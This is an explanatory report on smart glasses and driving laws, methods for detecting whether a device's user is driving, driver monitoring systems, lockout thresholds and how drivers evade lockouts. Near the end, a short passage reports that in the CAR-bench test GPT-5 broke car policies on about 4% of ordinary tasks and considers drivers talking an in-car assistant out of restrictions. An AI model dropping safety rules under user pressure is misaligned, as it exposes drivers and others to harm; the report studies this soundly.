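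A bill that Connecticut legislators considered in 2026 could affect smart glasses, though it never mentions them. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis HB 5463* (2026) explains that the bill defines hands-free mode by how a person uses a device, not by the device's features. Drivers could talk and listen without holding or touching the device, except for a single tap or swipe to turn it on or off. They also couldn't drive with a video in view, whether on a portable device or an installed screen.

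Separating speech from pictures is a sensible way to keep new products from quickly making the law obsolete. But the bill would also prohibit "holding or supporting" a device with any part of the body. Glasses rest on the nose and ears, so a strict reading might ban wearing even audio-only glasses. The drafters were probably thinking of a phone on the driver's lap.

Outside the United States, the debate is mostly about privacy. Reuters' *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026) reports that governments, courts and companies are considering restrictions because wearers can photograph, film or record other people. Such rules could ban the glasses from courtrooms without affecting how drivers use them.

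### The case for a ban

Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias backed the law. In a statement reprinted in Citizen Newspaper Group's *General Assembly Passes Giannoulias Measure Targeting Emerging Distracted Driving Threats*, he argued that AI glasses could divert a driver's attention, reduce awareness of the surroundings and slow reactions. The announcement cited national figures for all distracted driving but none for glasses. That is understandable for a new product, since crash data would become available only after crashes had happened.

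A ban also doesn't depend on which safety features manufacturers include. Driving detection on Meta's glasses protects only people who turn it on, and another company could sell glasses with no driving mode. The Illinois law already applies to every brand.

The third argument is about enforcement. An officer can see a phone in a driver's hand, but according to Android Authority, it could be extremely hard to tell by watching whether someone is interacting with smart glasses. A driver who was reading messages could claim to have been on a hands-free call, and removing the hands-free exemption takes away that excuse.

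But this helps less than it seems to, because the law bans only use. The driver can instead claim that the glasses were off, and an officer at the roadside has little way of checking. New York's presumption would solve this problem for the police but shift the burden of proof to people who need their glasses to see.

In *Illinois smart glasses driving ban continues ongoing efforts*, a TechRadar opinion piece from June 2026, Hector says that a blanket rule is simple, while detailed exceptions written today could cause confusion and legal disputes as the products change. Hector also notes that Illinois already prohibits drivers from wearing headphones that play into both ears, so restricting sound is not new there. But smart glasses leave the ears open, which makes them more like the car's speakers than headphones.

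### The case against it

The strongest objection to the Illinois rule is that it covers glasses without a display. In the reprinted announcement, the state justifies removing the hands-free exemption by "the unique safety risks associated with wearable visual technology", but audio-only glasses have no such technology. Their wearer hears the same assistant that is legal through a phone, a dashboard or a one-ear headset, and there is no obvious reason why it should be more distracting through glasses. If Illinois believes that talking to an assistant is too dangerous, it should restrict dashboard assistants as well.

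Some critics worry about police stops. Many smart glasses look like ordinary ones, and Hector quotes a Reddit user who fears that an officer could pull over anyone wearing glasses and claim to have mistaken them for smart ones. The same user linked to a Florida case in which an officer accused a woman of texting with a phone in her right hand and persisted even after she showed that she had no right hand. One case doesn't show how often this would happen, but a law about something officers can hardly see gives them a lot of discretion.

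Another commenter suspected that the law's real purpose was to stop people from recording the police. The text doesn't fit this theory well, because it exempts drivers parked on the shoulder, where many traffic stops take place. A driver could film the officer there without breaking this law.

Illinois law gives makers no reason to build a better driving mode. If a company sold glasses that locked the display at driving speed and limited the assistant to short spoken answers, customers in Illinois would still break the law by using them while driving, just like owners of glasses with no restrictions.

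### Combining the two

A ban and a lockout can make up for each other's weaknesses. Enforcing a ban depends on police noticing violations, while a lockout depends on the manufacturer building one and on drivers not claiming to be passengers.

For head-worn displays, the evidence supports both a legal ban and a technical lockout. Reading a message on Google Glass impaired driving even though the screen was near the driver's line of sight, and few drivers have a good reason to read messages at 65 mph. A state could ban the use of these displays while driving and require makers to disable the wake gestures at driving speed. A driver who got past the lockout by saying "I'm a passenger" would then be knowingly breaking the law.

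For speech, glasses should follow the same rules as phones. This would bring back some of the enforcement problem, because a driver could claim they were only listening. But a working lock on the display would make that claim much more likely to be true.

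## How well can a device tell that its user is driving?

Before locking a feature, a device has to determine whether the vehicle is moving and whether its user is driving. A car can detect its own movement almost perfectly and a phone can do so fairly well, but telling the driver from the passengers is much harder. In published tests, the better methods are right roughly 91% to 97% of the time, but most of those tests were small. The driving modes on today's phones don't use such methods. Cui, Sun and Shin (2026), in *UWB-Based Localization of Smartphones inside a Vehicle to Prevent Distracted Driving*, point out that Apple's Driving Focus and Google's Android Auto rely mainly on satellite positioning or Bluetooth and can't determine whether a phone belongs to the driver.

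### Is the vehicle moving?

The best evidence comes from the car's sensors, which measure gear and wheel speed with almost no delay and work in tunnels and traffic jams. A phone or a pair of glasses gets these readings only if the car shares them. A Bluetooth connection alone shows only that the phone is near the car, which could be parked.

A phone can estimate its speed from satellite positioning, without data from the car. *Quantifying time spent outdoors*, which describes a method for health research, gives a typical rule that counts a minute as driving if the average speed over that minute is above 25 km/h (about 16 mph). A lockout based on this rule could take a minute to start. It would miss a driver in slow traffic and lock out a fast cyclist, and the phone would lose the satellite signal in a tunnel.

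Stops are harder to classify. The same method counts a pause of less than three minutes as part of the drive if there is driving directly before and after it. This works well for records of past trips, but a phone at a red light has no record of what happens next. It could stay locked for three minutes whenever the car stops, which would annoy people who have parked, or unlock sooner and let the driver start an email at the light.

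*VJA* (2019), a paper on detecting journeys, mentions as another clue that people usually walk when they change means of transport. A phone could therefore stay locked until it registers footsteps. This would work even in a long traffic jam, but it would also lock out a driver who has parked and wants to answer emails before getting out.

Phones also contain an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Activity recognition software uses such sensors to label what the user is doing, such as walking or riding in a vehicle. Motion sensors keep working in tunnels, but a train passenger can move as fast as a driver, so speed alone doesn't distinguish them. Some software tries to tell them apart; the app in *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents* predicts whether each trip was by car, bus or train. Meta's driving detection is only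 as accurate as the paired phone's.

Even a perfect speed reading cannot distinguish a driver from a passenger. In 2011, Yang, Sidhom and colleagues calculated in *Detecting Driver Phone Use Leveraging Car Speakers* that about 38% of car trips included passengers. The figure is rough because it comes from a US federal database that covers only trips that ended in a fatal crash.

### Finding the phone's seat

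Cars already have a sensor in the front passenger seat for the airbag and the seat-belt reminder. If the car can establish that every passenger seat is empty, any phone in use must be in the driver's hands. An occupied seat shows that there is a passenger, but not who is holding the phone. Cui and colleagues cite two experimental radio systems that detected which seats were occupied with 94.6% and 99% accuracy, but these have the same limitation.

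Yang's group used sound to locate the phone. The phone sends two very short, high-pitched beeps over Bluetooth to the car's stereo, which plays one through the left speaker and the other through the right a fixed time later. The phone records both and measures the gap between them. If the gap is shorter than the original, the phone is closer to the right-hand speaker, because the second beep had less distance to travel. Being 40 cm closer to one speaker than the other changes the gap by about 1.2 milliseconds, long enough for a phone that samples sound 44,100 times a second to take about 50 samples.

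The beeps are near the upper limit of human hearing, so most people don't notice them. But the method can locate only the phone connected to the stereo, and with two speakers it can't tell the driver from a passenger sitting directly behind.

Another method compares the phone's sideways acceleration in a turn with a reading from a reference device elsewhere in the car. The seat on the outside of a bend follows a wider curve than the seat on the inside, so a phone there registers a slightly stronger acceleration. The difference is the square of the car's turning rate multiplied by the distance between the two devices. In a sharp turn at 10 mph with a radius of 10 metres, devices 70 cm apart differ by about 0.14 m/s². In a gentle motorway bend at 65 mph with a radius of 600 metres, the difference is more than 80 times smaller, and vibration would easily hide it. The method may work while a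 driver leaves a car park, but not for someone who picks up a phone halfway along a straight motorway.

Cui and colleagues list other approaches with similar drawbacks. One, based on how the phone tilts with the car, had a reported accuracy of 100%, but the user has to hold the phone at the same angle throughout. Another, which combines Bluetooth signal strength with motion sensors, requires the phone's starting position.

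A phone's camera can also help, since the view from the driver's seat differs from the view from the others. Knutson, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically identifying a mobile phone user's position within a vehicle*, took 12,042 pictures from the seats of 120 cars and trucks and trained a neural network to recognise the driver's seat. On vehicles not used in training, it was right 94.9% of the time. But always answering "passenger" would have been right about 69% of the time, because about that share of all the pictures came from passenger seats. The researchers also took the pictures deliberately, following prompts from an app, whereas a phone held low in a driver's lap may capture little of the vehicle's interior.

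### The newest test: radio echoes

In May 2026, Cui and colleagues presented a system that uses a car's ultra-wideband radios to detect whether a phone is on the driver's side. BMW, Tesla and Hyundai, among others, have put these radios in cars so that a phone can serve as a key. The radios send very short pulses, which reach the phone directly and also bounce off the doors, seats and dashboard. The pattern of echoes depends on where the phone is, and the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that indicate the driver's side.

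The radio usually sits on the car's centre line, for example near the rear-view mirror, where it produces almost the same echoes for both front seats. Accuracy there fell below 70% for some phone locations. The researchers solved this by mounting the radio above the steering column, or by leaving it near the mirror and adding a small metal shield on one side. Many cars already have this type of radio, but carmakers would have to move it or add a shield to use this method.

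Constant use of the radio would drain the phone's battery, so the phone checks its location only after its motion sensors detect that someone has moved it. In city driving, the sensors detected 94 of 100 moves between seats or to and from the cup holder. The location check was correct in 90 of 94 cases with the radio above the steering column and in 82 of 90 with the shield. The check took about 1.4 seconds, or 3.2 seconds when two phones moved at once.

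Both steps have to succeed, so at rates of 94% and 96%, the phone would have the right label after about 90% of moves. If the first step misses a move from the passenger to the driver, the phone may stay unlocked until the next check. Cui and colleagues suggest a routine check every few minutes to limit such errors.

The tests covered three car models, and a classifier trained on a BMW saloon was a little less accurate in a Honda SUV. The tests required a separate radio kit attached to a Samsung phone, because phone operating systems don't give apps access to the raw echo data. Until Apple and Google change this, outside developers can't offer the method on ordinary phones.

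### Recognising the driver from movement

Drivers and passengers also move differently. *TEXIVE* (2013) describes a phone system that looks for differences in how they get into the car. If it works, the phone can identify the driver before the car moves, but a phone carried in a bag provides little evidence.

In *Efficient Smartphone Sensor Analysis for Behavioral Profiling in Transportation Research*, Lozano and Neal (2024) separated drivers from passengers with up to 97% accuracy, using as little as three seconds of motion data. This would be fast enough for a lockout, but the 97% is the best result from 504 combinations of settings and classifiers, and the data came from 145 staged trips by six volunteers around one campus. With so few people, a classifier may learn the volunteers' individual habits or the quirks of their phones as well as general signs of driving.

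*Validation of a smartphone telematics algorithm for classifying driver trips*, by Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, provides the best evidence from real trips. They tested an app that uses the same algorithms as leading US car insurers, which need to know whether a customer was driving before they judge the driving. The study's registration, University of Pennsylvania's *Way To Drive Validation Study*, lists 62 participants. Participants reviewed their trips in the app for four weeks and reported mistakes. The app correctly labelled 97.5% of the trips they drove and 91.2% of the trips they didn't. The second figure varied a lot between people (standard deviation 14.8 percentage points), so the app probably mistook some frequent passengers for drivers much more often than the average suggests. If participants overlooked any mistakes, the true accuracy was lower.

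An insurer can wait until a trip ends to determine whether the phone's user was driving, but a lockout needs that information in the first few seconds. An insurer's label also applies to the whole trip, even if the driver hands the phone to someone else on the way. Marmalade, which sells car insurance in Britain, says on its help page *Can a passenger use my phone during the journey* that its technology "can't distinguish between the driver or the passenger holding the phone". It advises customers not to let anyone in the car use the phone.

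Hardware in the car might solve the problem of the borrowed phone. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) describes a unit by Richter and colleagues that picks up phones' cellular signals inside the cabin and combines them with motion data. It works without the driver's cooperation or advance information about the number of phones. Its reported accuracy was 98.4%, though it had difficulty distinguishing a phone in the driver's right hand from one near the gear shift.

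The table compares the main results.

| Method | Accuracy | Test conditions | Main weakness for a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps from the car's speakers (Yang and colleagues) | Over 90%, about 95% with calibration | Two phone models, two cars | Locates only the connected phone |
| Acceleration in turns | Over 91%, according to Cui and colleagues | Several turns per decision | Needs turns and a reference device |
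| Radio echoes (Cui and colleagues) | 91% to 96% | City driving, two cars | Phones withhold the data |
| Phone camera (Knutson and colleagues) | 94.9% | 1,686 prompted pictures | The camera needs a clear view of the cabin |
| Phone motion, staged trips (Lozano and Neal) | Up to 97% | 145 trips, six volunteers | Unproven on new users |
| Phone motion, real trips (Ebert and colleagues) | 96.5% | Four weeks of participants' own trips | Labels whole trips |

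### Sensors on the wrist and head

Wearables could in principle do better than a phone, because they stay on the body. A watch moves with the hand that turns the steering wheel, and glasses move with the head when a driver checks the mirrors.

*Driver State and Behavior Detection Through Smart Wearables* (2021) reports that smartwatches could accurately classify what drivers were doing in ordinary driving. But that task is easier than telling a driver from a passenger, because the wearer is already known to be driving. A watch may also register very little if the wearer steers with the other hand.

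*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a survey from November 2026, describes systems that recognise activities by combining head movement with eye movement, which they track with a camera or a laser. Another system, ActSonic, sends sound from the frame and analyses the echoes from the wearer's face and upper body. This kind of sensing looks promising because a driver's eyes return to the road in a way that a passenger's usually don't. But these systems are designed to recognise activities in general, and their results don't establish how often they would confuse a driver with a front passenger who is also watching the road.

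### Can the assistant work it out from speech or pictures?

What people say sometimes reveals whether they are driving. "Find me a petrol station, I'm nearly out" sounds like a driver, while "tell Sam we'll be ten minutes late" could come from anyone in the car. No published test seems to measure how accurately a language model can make this judgement. Afroze and colleagues, for example, told their models who was speaking instead of having them infer it.

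Some research has used sound to work out where a voice comes from. In *Recognizing Driver Talking Direction in Running Vehicles with a Smartphone*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2019) used acoustic fingerprints, the distinctive way sound reflects around the cabin, to recognise the direction of a driver's speech. Yang and colleagues mention earlier systems that used several microphones to locate the person talking in a car. A car that can locate the voice doesn't need to guess from the words whether the speaker is driving. This won't help with glasses, because the wearer's voice always comes from the same place relative to the microphones.

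If the user mentions being at the wheel, an assistant can restrict itself even if the sensors haven't detected driving. But it shouldn't assume that a user who hasn't mentioned driving is a passenger, since most drivers have no reason to say that they are driving.

A picture from the glasses' camera would probably be more informative, because a driver looking ahead has a steering wheel directly in front. The nearest evidence is a phone-camera study by Knutson's group, in which a small network from 2021 was right about 95% of the time. Today's models interpret pictures far better, so they could probably match that accuracy in daylight, but this is a guess until someone tests them in moving cars and at night.

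### How good are driver monitoring systems?

A camera-based driver monitoring system does not need to find the driver, because its camera points at the driver's seat. It estimates where the driver is looking and warns them if they look away for too long. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a report by the American motoring association AAA, calls these systems direct. Indirect systems have no camera and judge attention only from how the driver moves the steering wheel.

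If the camera shows the driver repeatedly looking down at a phone, the car could also signal a linked phone to lock. This would work even if the phone had mistaken its user for a passenger.

The EU has required distraction warnings in new vehicle types since July 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report from the British transport research company TRL.

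Independent tests have found large differences in quality. For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), the British magazine What Car? drove six new cars twice around a 10-mile route. On the first drive, the driver paid attention to the road, so any warning was likely to be false. On the second, the driver looked at the touchscreen, out of the side window and down at their lap for up to five seconds.

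A Mazda gave no false warnings and reacted to long looks away from the road after about three seconds. A Leapmotor gave three false warnings, one of them while the driver was looking at the road ahead, but gave no warning when the driver looked down at their lap for three seconds. An MG gave two false warnings. In a Lexus, the driver had to raise the seat so the camera could see their eyes, and in a Volvo, an arm on the wheel easily blocked the camera.

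Six cars and one route are too few for reliable error rates, but the results show that a system can be both too sensitive and too lax, as the Leapmotor's was. A lockout tied to such a camera would sometimes block an attentive driver and fail to block a distracted one.

False warnings also affect whether people keep the system on. What Car? reports that many drivers find the systems annoying enough to turn off. However, 87% of the 3,475 American owners surveyed in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) said they had the system on for most or all of their drives. Most people may therefore accept a well-designed camera, although owners who dislike a system may be less likely to answer a survey about it.

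The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group funded by insurers, tested 14 Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down and let go of the wheel. For hands-free systems, the driver also held a phone-sized foam block. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that no system met all the monitoring requirements. Ford's came close, but they didn't detect that the driver's hands were busy with the block. BMW's didn't react to a covered lens or face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no monitoring camera. Carmakers may have since fixed some of these faults through software updates.

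### Sunglasses, darkness and skin tone

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets the most detailed public requirements for driver monitoring. To earn points under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a monitoring system must work for men and women from their late teens to 80, for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale (which runs from light to dark), and for eyes that open between 6 and 12 mm. It must also work in light from 1 lux, about as dark as a dimly lit road at night, to 100,000 lux, which is bright sunshine.

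The rules are more lenient about things that cover the face. The system must work with lightly tinted sunglasses, beards and face masks. It may stop working with very dark sunglasses, a hat, a fringe over the eyes or thick eyelash make-up, as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds. Only the tint at the camera's wavelength counts, so sunglasses that look dark to people may be clear to an infrared camera.

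Someone who always drives in very dark sunglasses and a cap could therefore own a highly rated car whose camera rarely works. The system may also need up to a minute of driving before it starts measuring attention. A lockout that relied on the camera would need another signal at these times. The gear selector is the obvious choice, since it works whatever the driver is wearing.

Carmakers mostly provide the evidence on driver monitoring themselves, in a dossier that Euro NCAP reviews before a laboratory checks some of the results. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) now includes an on-road evaluation and a set of accessories that cover the face. Richard Schram, Euro NCAP's technical director, told What Car? that some manufacturers had been "cutting corners" and that the 2026 changes would let Euro NCAP look at performance on the road.

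It is harder to establish whether the systems work equally well for everyone. Neither What Car? nor IIHS reported results by skin tone, age or sex. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of software that reads emotions from faces, lists driver monitoring as one use of such software. It found that people with the darkest skin made up less than 2% of the samples in its dataset. A system trained on such data could easily perform worse for dark-skinned drivers, though the study did not test cars. *TrustSkin* also criticises the Fitzpatrick scale as biased toward lighter skin and unsuitable for testing fairness. Euro NCAP allows carmakers to use other scales, but a system could pass on the Fitzpatrick scale with little testing on very dark skin.

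### What the errors mean for 100 people

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to show both how often a detector misses drivers and how often it locks out passengers. Suppose 100 people are using their phones in moving cars, 65 of them are driving, and a detector correctly identifies 95% of the drivers and 80% of the passengers. It would miss about 3 drivers and wrongly lock the phones of 7 of the 35 passengers.

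A detector that relies on speed alone locks out all 100 people. If it measures speed correctly, it misses no drivers, but it wrongly locks out all 35 passengers. The last row of the table uses the rates that Ebert and colleagues measured for whole trips.

| Detector | Drivers missed | Passengers falsely locked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0 of 65 | 35 of 35 |
| Invented detector | About 3 of 65 | 7 of 35 |
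| Rates from the insurance algorithm | About 2 of 65 | About 3 of 35 |

If a passenger and a driver each make ten trips a week, the hypothetical detector would wrongly restrict the passenger about twice a week and fail to restrict the driver about once every two weeks. The errors would probably be less evenly spread than this, because someone with an unusual car or way of holding the phone would repeatedly get the same wrong result.

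The share of locks that are false also depends on the proportion of users who are driving. On a train, none of the 100 passengers is driving, so every lock is false. Among people who commute alone by car, everyone is driving, so the 20% error rate for passengers has no effect.

### When should the device lock?

A detector can rarely establish for certain that the user is driving. The insurance algorithm, for example, scores each trip from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the user was driving. Someone has to choose the score at which the lock takes effect, and the right choice depends on how bad each kind of error is.

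Let p be the probability that the user is driving. C_false is the cost of a false lock, and C_miss is the cost of a missed driver. If the device locks, it makes a mistake only when the user isn't driving, so the average cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't lock, the average cost is p × C_miss. Locking is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false. The device should therefore lock when

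p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to detect a driver and locking out a passenger were equally bad, the device should lock when the probability that its user is driving exceeds 50%. Knutson's group used a threshold of 0.5 on their network's score. That is a natural choice for measuring accuracy but a poor one for a lockout, because failing to detect a driver can lead to a crash, while a false lock usually just annoys a passenger.

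The first case is a fairly harmless function, long spoken answers, which the device locks by keeping the assistant's answers short. If a false lock is four times as bad as a missed driver, because passengers lose something useful and the added danger to drivers is small, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. In the example, speed alone gives only a 65% probability that the user is driving, so the device should leave long answers on. If the invented detector classifies the user as a driver, the probability rises to about 90%, and the device should shorten its answers.

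For video on the phone's screen, if a missed driver is 19 times as bad as a false lock, the threshold for locking is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A speed-only detector should therefore lock video for everyone. The invented detector doesn't change this, even for users it classifies as passengers. That group contains 28 real passengers and about 3 drivers, so a user in it still has about a 10% chance of being a driver, twice the threshold.

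A better detector could unlock the video. With the insurance algorithm's rates, a person classified as a passenger has slightly less than a 5% chance of driving, which is just low enough to unlock it. Adding a second detector as good as the invented one would also be enough. If both classified the user as a passenger and their errors were unrelated, the chance that the user was driving would fall below 1%. But two detectors that use the phone's motion sensors would often make the same mistake, so it would be better to combine motion sensing with a different source, such as a radio in the car.

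A detector can therefore be good enough for one function but not for another, so an assistant should have a separate threshold for each function. For the email request, the device could read out a short summary even if the user is probably driving, but display the full text only if it is nearly certain that the user is not driving.

The harms in these examples are guesses, and nobody can currently measure them well, especially for speech. The detector's score also has to be a true probability. A score of 90 is misleading if only 70% of the people who get it are driving. The rule also assumes that locking out a driver removes all the danger. If the driver then picks up another phone, the lock prevents less harm, and the threshold should be higher.

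### What better sensing costs in privacy

Gear and speed reveal little about a person except that the car is moving. The more accurate methods need a camera, a microphone or a continuous record of how the phone moves, and these can reveal much more.

Companies already collect such data on a large scale. Arity, a US company that analyses driving data, describes in *Analytics in action* data from more than 45 million connections to American drivers, much of it through partnerships with consumer apps. Teoh (2025) reports in *Safe-driving apps open up a new information source for research* that insurance apps record every drive from start to finish, with times and locations. Teoh welcomes this as a way to find out what drivers were doing just before a crash. The records also show where a person lives, works and spends the night.

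People also tend to find other uses for sensing introduced for one purpose. *HearSmoking* (2025) describes a phone system that uses sound to detect whether a driver is smoking, and presents it as an option where privacy rules prevent companies from using cameras. The paper also suggests that Uber and Lyft could use the results as evidence when a passenger complains, and that the police could use them after an accident if the system sent them to the transport department. A driver who accepts a microphone for safety may not expect either use.

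Glasses that use a camera to look for a steering wheel also photograph passengers who haven't agreed to it. The glasses can limit this by taking a single picture only when their speed suggests they are in a vehicle and the user asks for a restricted function, and then deleting the picture.

A lockout needs only a yes or no, or at most a probability, which the device can compute without sending sensor data anywhere. Cui and colleagues' system already classifies radio echoes on the phone itself, but they have not yet studied how drivers would feel about the privacy of a system that may disable their phones against their will. For many cars, a simpler improvement would be for the car to signal to nearby devices whether it is in Park. This wouldn't identify the driver, but it would solve the problem of red lights and traffic jams without a camera or microphone.

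## How do people get around lockouts, and do lockouts still work?

For about a year, a feature called Passenger Play let drivers of some Teslas play video games on the central screen of a moving car if they pressed a button to say they were passengers. It is the best-documented case of people getting around a driving restriction, because the cars logged the games and had a sensor in the front passenger seat. NHTSA's *Tesla Passenger Play* (2023), which closed a federal investigation of 580,121 cars, reports that on about a third of the trips with Passenger Play in use, someone played while the car was moving and the sensor detected nobody in the passenger seat.

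When Tesla introduced games in June 2019, they worked only in Park and closed when the driver shifted out of it. An update in December 2020 let some games, mostly turn-based, keep running in Drive. In November 2021, Vince Patton, a Tesla owner, complained to NHTSA after discovering that drivers, not just passengers, could play them. NHTSA opened its investigation that December, and Tesla locked the games in moving cars within days.

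NHTSA dates the removal of Tesla's video game feature to December 21, 2022, but the year must be a typo for 2021. Software version 2021.44.25.1 removed the feature, and Associated Press' *Tesla to disable controversial video game feature after road-safety regulators open probe* (2021) reported in December 2021 that the first cars had already received the update.

### What the empty seats mean

The one-third figure is a share of trips, not the share of drivers who lied. A few keen players may account for many of the trips, and on some a back-seat passenger may have reached forward to play. But the figure leaves out drivers who played with someone sitting beside them. NHTSA calls the counted trips "apparent driver use", which is probably right for most of them.

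Tesla could have checked the declarations against the seat sensor, which was already working, and refused to start a game in Drive when the passenger seat was empty. That wouldn't have satisfied NHTSA, which also objected to passengers playing in the driver's line of sight. In the Model 3 and Model Y, which made up 86% of the cars, the speed appears only on the central screen, so a driver checking it would also see the game.

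Tesla argued that the design created no unreasonable risk. It cited the button and said that the game shrank to part of the screen when the car was moving, and that the pictures were fairly static and no more distracting than a navigation map. It also said it knew of no collisions linked to the feature and no rise in interventions by the cars' safety systems. NHTSA's records contained one complaint and no crashes.

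The lack of crashes is only weak evidence that Passenger Play was safe. People used it on a small share of trips and for only a year, and police often don't record distraction in their reports.

NHTSA concluded that "many drivers will disregard on-screen notifications" and that carmakers need technical controls to keep drivers from such activities. It added that the games matched several entries on its list of per se lockouts. The data support NHTSA's view of disclaimers well. Tesla's original rule shows that a technical control was practical, since a lock based on the gear selector doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

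### Other ways around a restriction

Drivers can also get past a phone's lockout with a false declaration. To unlock an iPhone in its driving mode, the user has to confirm "I'm not driving." In a telephone survey from early 2018, most people who had recently used the mode knew about this override but said they seldom used it, according to IIHS's *Modest use for iPhone 'Do Not Disturb' blocker* (2019). They may have underreported their use of it, since they would have been admitting to a stranger that they use a phone while driving. They had also chosen to use the mode, so they had less reason to override it than people who have a lock forced on them.

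Financial rewards give people another reason to lie about whether they were driving. In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) offered insurance customers up to $100 for staying off their phones. Customers had up to five days to relabel a drive as a passenger trip, which would remove any phone use on that drive from their record. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis using the app's original labels. The main results held, so cheating, if there was any, wasn't enough to explain them.

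The simplest way to avoid an optional mode is to leave it off, which requires no lying or technical skill. Far more people do this than use any other method described here.

Some drivers instead buy hardware to defeat the sensor checks that lockouts rely on. Aftermarket modules can make a moving car's screen behave as though the car were parked, and weights on the steering wheel can imitate a driver's hand. Covering the cabin camera also interferes with these checks and costs even less.

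In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the US government to act on the misuse of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with an obstructed cabin camera, or with drivers who use sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection.

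The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged. They also don't establish whether the drivers deliberately defeated the attention check or whether it failed to detect their closed eyes. A better camera would help with failed detection, but not if a driver had taped over the lens.

Other drivers exploit gaps in the rule. *Teenage Driver Cellular Phone Use During the First Year of Driving* (Creaser, 2014) describes teenagers whose phones blocked calls and texts in the car. Some started a call before they started the engine, and others found voice apps that the block didn't cover. Some borrowed a phone, which even a flawless lock on their own phone couldn't prevent.

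### Responding to tampering

A device can detect some kinds of tampering and lock in response. Meta's smart glasses have a light that shows other people when the camera is recording, and some owners have disabled it to film in secret. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the glasses already turned off the camera if something covered the light. In July 2026, Meta announced an update to its second-generation glasses that also turns off the camera if the light has been tampered with or destroyed. Meta is also removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offer to disable the light, and may ban them or take legal action.

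This rule protects privacy, but a driving lockout could work the same way. If something blocks the cabin camera or the speed signal disappears, the device would restrict the assistant until the signal returns. Meta's own driving detection does the opposite and leaves the display on when it has no motion data.

Locking after every lost signal would also lock out honest users, such as someone who drops the glasses and breaks the light. In a car, a milder response is to use the gear selector instead, and to restrict everything only if that signal is missing too.

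### Can a driver talk an assistant out of it?

Drivers can argue with a language model, unlike a navigation screen, but no published study seems to have measured how often they persuade an in-car assistant to drop a driving restriction. The closest evidence is the CAR-bench test, in which GPT-5 broke one of the car's policies on about 4% of single attempts at ordinary tasks. The rate could be higher with a driver who keeps insisting.

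The easiest argument for a driver to make is "It's fine, I'm in the passenger seat." It is also the hardest to check, because a model without data from the seats can't tell whether it's true. Passenger Play relied on the same kind of declaration and gives some idea of how reliable those are. Persuading the assistant matters much less if the car cuts its connection to the mailbox while in Drive.

### How false declarations change the error count

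In the earlier example of 100 phone users, 65 of them driving, the hypothetical detector missed about 3 drivers and wrongly locked out 7 passengers. Suppose the phones now have a button that lifts the lock. All 7 passengers press it, and so does one in five of the roughly 62 caught drivers. The number of unrestricted drivers rises from about 3 to about 16 (3.25 plus 12.35 before rounding).

| Situation | Drivers left unrestricted | Passengers falsely locked |
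|---|---|---|
| Invented detector, no button | About 3 of 65 | 7 of 35 |
| Invented detector, one caught driver in five lies | About 16 of 65 | 0 of 35 |
| Invented detector, one caught driver in ten lies | About 9 of 65 | 0 of 35 |
| Perfect detector, one driver in five lies | 13 of 65 | 0 of 35 |

The one-in-five rate is an assumption. The real rate can't be estimated from the Passenger Play figure, which counts only trips on which people played and so leaves out drivers who never opened a game. But the table shows that once there is a button, drivers' honesty matters more than the detector's accuracy. Making the detector perfect removes only about 3 of the 16 unrestricted drivers, while halving the share of drivers who lie removes 6.

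A declaration also becomes less believable as the detector improves. The invented detector lets most passengers through without one, so only about 19 people press the button, and about 12 of them, or 64%, are driving. A detector based only on speed locks everyone, so all 35 passengers have to press the button, along with 13 drivers, and only 27% of the people who press it are driving.

A declaration can still be enough to unlock some functions. In the previous example, the device restricted long spoken answers once the chance that the user was driving reached 80%, and locked video once it reached 5%. With either detector, the chance that a person who presses the button is driving falls between those two figures, so the device should restore long answers but keep video locked unless a seat sensor or some other signal supports the declaration.

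### How many people turn driving modes on?

About one in five owners of compatible iPhones had set Apple's driving mode to turn on automatically, according to the IIHS survey. The survey included 800 drivers with smartphones, half of whom had a compatible iPhone. Most of the iPhone owners who hadn't set it that way said they needed their phone while driving, worried about missing something important, or didn't know about the feature or its settings.

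Anderson, Young and colleagues (2025) found a similar level of use years later in *Increasing the Use of Smartphone-Limiting Technology to Combat Distracted Driving*. They surveyed 300 US drivers online about the driving modes on iPhones and Android phones. Only 21% currently used one, 16% had stopped, and 63% had never used one.

People most often said they didn't use the mode, or had stopped using it, because they wanted navigation or music. Both still work in the mode, so the researchers attributed this to misunderstanding. That may be only part of the explanation, because young drivers in the on-road study that followed gave the same reasons even after training. On an iPhone, they had to operate maps and music by voice while in the mode, and they may have preferred to tap. Of the people who had stopped using the mode, 60% said they forgot to turn it on and 42% believed they could drive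 safely while messaging.

EverDrive, an app that tracks how people drive, produced much higher figures. AppleInsider reports that the app detected Apple's mode on 80% of iPhones in the first weeks after the mode's launch in September 2017, though about 27% of users later disabled it. EverDrive's users had installed an app to monitor their own driving, so they were probably more safety-conscious than average, and Apple had just prompted them to try the mode. Among those who kept it on, phone use while driving fell by only about 8%.

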